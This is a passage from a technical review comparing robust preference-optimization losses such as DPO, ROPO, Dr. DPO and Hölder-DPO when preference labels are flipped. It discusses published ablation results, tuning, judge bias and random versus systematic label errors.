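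Filtering does not automatically restore calibration either. If annotators prefer the first response 90% of the time on 100 comparable pairs, and 20% of the labels are then flipped, on average 74 labels favor the first response and 26 the second. Of those 26, 18 are flips and 8 are real minority opinions. All 26 have the same margin, so a filter that ranks pairs by margin cannot separate the flips from the minority opinions. If it removes all 26, the remaining labels are unanimous, and DPO pushes the margin up without limit. To bring DPO back to 90%, the filter would have to remove about 18 of the 26, and setting that number requires knowing the flip rate.

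## Experiments that compare the losses under flipped labels

Experiments that change only the loss give the best evidence about gradient weights. Methods for noisy preferences often also change the training data, by dropping suspicious pairs or adding new ones, so a better score could come from either the loss or the data.

### ROPO's loss on its own

Liang and colleagues ran such a test in an ablation that added the components of a method one at a time. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback Binarized, a dataset of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table gives win rates in percent.

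| Training | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.60 | 86.21 | 82.67 |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.19 | 87.58 | 86.34 |
| Loss and filtering | 89.44 | 88.20 | 88.07 |
| Loss, filtering and new pairs | 91.06 | 88.63 | 87.70 |

Training with DPO scores 1.4 points higher than training with ROPO's loss when no labels are flipped, but 1.4 points lower at 20% flips and 3.7 points lower at 40%. If the gap changes linearly between 0% and 20%, the two are equal at a flip rate of about 10%. This crossover would be expected if the extra weight DPO gives to pairs where the model disagrees with the label mostly corrects the model when labels are good but mostly misleads it when they are bad.

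The evidence for DPO's lead on unflipped data is weak, though. The 1.4-point gap is about 11 answers out of 805, less than one standard error if the two sets of judgments are independent. DPO's 90.60 also comes from a different experiment, as it is the published score of Zephyr-7B-β, which another group trained. Liu and colleagues give Zephyr's official settings as β = 0.01 and a batch size of 128, whereas Liang and colleagues used batches of 512 and found that a β of 0.1 worked better than 0.5 for dialogue. Without the borrowed score, the table shows only that going from 20% to 40% flips lowers the score by 3.5 points for DPO and 1.2 points for ROPO's loss.

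Nishimori and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.2-3B, using ROPO's loss but not its filtering or new pairs. They trained on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback Binarized and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' answers with reference responses.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.3 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| Conservative DPO | 60.2 | 56.8 | 55.4 | 54.4 |
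| Robust DPO | 60.4 | 58.1 | 56.6 | 55.2 |
| ROPO's loss | 62.9 | 62.9 | 61.0 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 61.2 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 63.3 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss outperforms DPO at every flip rate in these results. Its lead is 3.0 points without flips and 5.2 points with 40% of labels flipped. On Anthropic's HH dataset, the lead grows from 1.3 to 2.5 points.

The first column also gives a rough idea of the measurement noise. Nishimori and colleagues set the assumed flip rate to the true one, so conservative and robust DPO are identical to DPO when there are no flips. The three scores differ by at most 0.2 points on either dataset, much less than the sigmoid loss's lead. However, the ten repetitions behind each score only sampled new answers from a trained model, so they don't show how much scores vary between training runs.

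ROPO's first-epoch scores on TL;DR probably reflect the loss alone too, because filtering seems to start later. With Llama-2-7B and no added flips, its first-epoch score is 25 points higher than DPO's. So DPO does better on unflipped data in only one comparison, which relies on a score taken from elsewhere. These comparisons don't show what happens with clean labels, because all the datasets contain some wrong labels before any are flipped.

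### IPO, conservative DPO and robust DPO

Liang and colleagues also compared the full ROPO method with the convex losses on two models and three datasets. The table shows two of the six model-dataset combinations.

| Method | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback, no flips | 40% flips | Llama-2-7B, TL;DR, no flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.60 | 82.67 | 56.80 | 35.20 |
| IPO | 88.45 | 82.86 | 54.20 | 51.60 |
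| Conservative DPO | 76.27 | 58.88 | 52.20 | 43.00 |
| Robust DPO | 86.96 | 83.23 | 54.80 | 46.00 |
| Full ROPO | 91.06 | 87.70 | 78.80 | 79.20 |

Robust DPO scores below DPO in all six combinations without flips and above it in all six at 40% flips. This crossover is more consistent than the one for ROPO's loss, even though robust DPO gives a flipped pair more weight than DPO does. A crossover is therefore not evidence that the improvement comes from reducing the weight on disagreement. Robust DPO's crossover may come from overcorrection, because the assumed flip rates that Liang and colleagues tried seem to have started at 10%, which is too high for a dataset with few errors.

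Nishimori and colleagues gave robust DPO the exact flip rate in their tests, and it still did no better than DPO. This is weak evidence against robust DPO, because the formula printed in their paper has a sign error. If their code has the same error, they tested a rescaled version of conservative DPO instead.

With 40% of the labels flipped, IPO beats DPO in three of the six combinations and loses in the other three. IPO does not collapse despite its unbounded weight, which fits the earlier result that random flips mainly strengthen its regularization.

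Conservative DPO does very badly with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. Liang and colleagues print its formula with the two weights swapped, which would train the model towards the response labeled worse. This is probably a misprint, since conservative DPO scores close to DPO in several other combinations of model and dataset, but it makes the low scores harder to interpret.

Full ROPO leads DPO by 22 points on TL;DR with no labels flipped. Liang and colleagues attribute its lead on unflipped data to errors already in the datasets. But full ROPO also trains on new pairs, and at 20% flips its TL;DR scores come from the third epoch while DPO's come from the first. The ablation on UltraFeedback better shows what each part adds. At 40% flips, the loss adds 3.7 points and filtering adds another 1.7, while the new pairs lower the score by 0.4.

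### Dr. DPO

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's HH dataset. They measured how often the implicit reward ranked test pairs in the labeled order, and how often GPT-4 rated the model's answer above the dataset's preferred response.

| Loss | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
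| Conservative DPO | 63.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| Robust DPO | 64.4 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO's win rate rises by 5 points when 40% of the labels are flipped, although its accuracy falls by 7. When Wu and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, the win rate still rose by 3 points. Random flips add no information about which answers are better. They may have acted as extra regularization, or GPT-4's ratings may depend on qualities that the HH labels don't reflect. Either way, Dr. DPO's 12.7-point lead over DPO in win rate at 40% flips is hard to read as a measure of robustness. Its lead in accuracy, 2.6 points without flips and 3.6 points at 40%, is more believable.

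With 40% of the labels flipped, the policies trained with DPO and Dr. DPO had similar divergences from the reference policy (8.3 and 8.0), so a larger divergence does not explain Dr. DPO's better results. Dr. DPO also did better than DPO with a larger model, Llama-2-13B, winning 63.7% of comparisons while DPO won 59.1%.

### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues tested Hölder-DPO on data where the correct labels are known. GPT-2-large continued movie reviews from their first 20 tokens, and a sentiment classifier decided which of two continuations was more positive. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference, reversed 10 to 40 percent of the labels in a training set of 10,000 pairs, and scored the trained models with the same classifier. Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward at every flip rate, and its reward kept rising after the rewards for the other losses had leveled off.

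The setting γ, which controls how strongly Hölder-DPO discounts disagreement, greatly affects the results. The table shows results with 40% of the labels flipped, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

| γ | Average reward | Estimated flip rate | Share of flagged pairs that were flipped | Share of flipped pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
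| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

The reward is low at γ = 1 even though the loss already redescends there. With 40% of the labels flipped, the shared margin stops growing at about 0.4 when γ = 1, but has no upper limit when γ = 2. This task favors an overconfident policy because more positive text always earns more reward and the data contains no pairs that are nearly tied.

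The Hölder-DPO paper also tests dialogue models on Golden HH, a version of the HH dataset whose preferred responses come from GPT-4. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rates with both Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2, and it detected the flipped pairs almost perfectly. These flips are probably easier to detect than most, because a model can learn GPT-4's style and flag every pair whose label favors the other response.

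OASST1, a set of conversations in 35 languages, is a harder test. With 40% of the labels flipped, the win rates were as follows.

| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.580 | 0.602 |
| Robust DPO | 0.574 | 0.599 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.606 | 0.620 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.631 | 0.647 |

Dr. DPO may have been at a disadvantage if these runs processed four pairs at a time, as the Golden HH runs did, because its reweighting is less reliable in small groups.

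### Cleaning the data and then using DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues then applied Hölder-DPO to the original HH dataset, without adding flips, and estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. They removed the pairs the method flagged and trained Phi-2 on the rest with several losses. Every loss gave better results on the cleaned data than on the raw data, and both DPO and Dr. DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the raw data.

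The result does not show that the removed pairs were mislabeled, though. In one published example, a user asks how to snort cocaine and both responses offer to help. Fujisawa and colleagues call the label a flip because the rejected response is slightly more informative, but an annotator who cared about safety could have deliberately chosen the less informative one. Dropping such pairs may help because neither response is worth imitating. Removing the same number of pairs at random, and separately removing the pairs with the highest loss under ordinary DPO, would provide controls to narrow down the cause.

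### FocalPO's test of right and wrong rankings

Liu and colleagues tested whether training should stress the pairs that a model ranks wrongly or those it ranks correctly. They compared DPO with two modified losses, without flipping any labels. Multiplying DPO's loss by 1 − p, which stresses wrongly ranked pairs, gave worse results than DPO. FocalPO, which stresses correctly ranked pairs by multiplying the loss by p^0.05, gave better results than DPO.

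The two changes to DPO's weights are asymmetric. With the factor 1 − p, the weight at a margin of −4 is 2.4 times its value at the start of training, compared with 2.0 times under DPO and 1.4 times under FocalPO. At a margin of +4, the factor 1 − p cuts this relative weight to about 1/24 of DPO's, while FocalPO leaves it almost unchanged. The loss with the factor 1 − p may therefore have failed because it gives too little weight to pairs the model has already learned, rather than because it gives more weight to mistakes.

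FocalPO raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B from 47.5% under DPO to 49.8% on AlpacaEval 2, and from 33.1% to 34.6% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. The gains with Mistral-7B were 1.5 and 0.7 points. It is doubtful that the weighting explains them, because those runs used a β of 0.01. With that β, a log-ratio gap of −100 gives a margin of −1, and at that margin FocalPO's relative weight is only 6% below DPO's.

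### Which property of the weight helps

ROPO's loss, the sigmoid loss, and Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO at their default settings give a pair at a given margin similar weights, relative to its weight at the start of training. All four beat DPO under random label flips, in experiments by four different groups. It is therefore fairly likely that the shape of the weight helps, but the language-model results do not show whether the improvement comes from the weight falling under strong disagreement or from the losses being symmetric or nearly so.

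A small experiment by Nishimori and colleagues comes closer. They trained an image network on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits to give the larger digit a higher reward. The labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, so about 9% of them favored the smaller digit before any were flipped. The table gives the accuracy on new pairs, in percent.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
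| Logistic, as in DPO | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Hinge | 89.4 | 74.5 | 57.6 |
| Unhinged | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |

The unhinged loss is symmetric and gives every pair the same weight. Its accuracy falls slowly as flips increase, but starts so low that it does not match the logistic loss's until 20% of labels are flipped. The sigmoid and ramp losses are also symmetric, but their weights vanish at extreme margins. They are far more accurate than the unhinged loss at every flip rate, so symmetry alone does not explain their results. Training lasted 100 epochs, long enough for a network to memorize flipped labels, and a vanishing weight probably prevents some of this memorization. Preference training for one to three epochs leaves less time to memorize them, so the benefit for language models may be smaller.

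Modeling the label errors does not guarantee an improvement over DPO. Cho and colleagues' PLC-DPO models them, but it lost its advantage over DPO without its warm-up phase and its gate on uncertain corrections.

### Learning rates and optimizers

The experiments share several weaknesses, which the next table summarizes.

| Study | Models | Learning rate | Judge | Added flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
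| Liang and colleagues | 7B | Tuned on unflipped data only | GPT-4 | Random |
| Nishimori and colleagues | 3B | Same for all losses | GPT-4o-mini | Random |
| Wu and colleagues | 2.8B and 13B | Same for DPO and Dr. DPO | GPT-4 | Random |
| Fujisawa and colleagues | 0.8B to 12B | Shared setup, no search reported | Sentiment classifier, GPT-4.1 nano | Random |
| Liu and colleagues | 7B and 8B | Tuned for each method with Llama-3 only | GPT-4 Turbo | None |

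None of the studies that added flips reports retuning the learning rate for each loss at each flip rate. DPO might do better on noisy labels with a lower learning rate or less training. Tuning can have an effect comparable to that of changing the loss. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, raising DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.15 increased its win rate on unflipped data from 54.4% to 55.4%, a gain equal to nearly half of Dr. DPO's lead.

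The overall scale of a loss matters less with Adam and its variant AdamW, which Fujisawa and colleagues used. For each parameter, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Doubling every gradient doubles both, so the step stays the same. Scale also seems to have mattered little in the runs by Nishimori and colleagues. At the start of training, ROPO's loss has about four times the weight of the sigmoid loss, yet the scores for the two losses never differ by more than 2.3 points.

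Adam does not fully cancel changes in gradient scale during a run. In the pooled model with 10% flips, the average weight at a margin of 4 is about a quarter of its starting value under DPO, but only about 1/200 under Hölder-DPO. At its usual setting, Adam's average of squared gradients covers roughly the last thousand steps, and the sentiment runs lasted about 940. Large early gradients would therefore keep later steps small, slowing Hölder-DPO much as a lower learning rate would. This slowdown could protect it from memorizing flipped labels, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Hölder-DPO's reward kept improving late in training. Comparing the losses at equal divergence from the reference, as Wu and colleagues did for Dr. DPO, would help separate the slowdown from the loss's other effects.

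### Judges and random flips

Win rates from different studies are not comparable. DPO scores 90.6% in one UltraFeedback experiment and 60.3% in another mainly because the opponents, judges and models differ. A 90% win rate against text-davinci-003 also leaves little room for a better method to show an advantage. GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback labels and judged the models that Liang and colleagues trained on them, so the models' scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4's preferences.

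Answer length can also change the size of a result. FocalPO's lead over DPO with Llama-3-8B is 2.3 points on plain win rate and 6.5 points after AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length. The experiments with flipped labels report plain win rates, so differences in answer length could hide or exaggerate the gap between two losses.

The flips added in these comparisons are all random, and symmetric losses have a theoretical guarantee for that case. Xu and colleagues argue that annotation errors depend on the content, and they predict each pair's flip probability from response length, the model's uncertainty about the text and the reward margin. Errors that follow a pattern can do much more harm than random ones, as Cho, Kim and Kim found when they flipped labels in favor of shorter responses. Giving less weight to pairs whose labels the model disagrees with helps only if the model learns the right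 answer first, because a model that has learned the annotators' bias will disagree with the correct labels.
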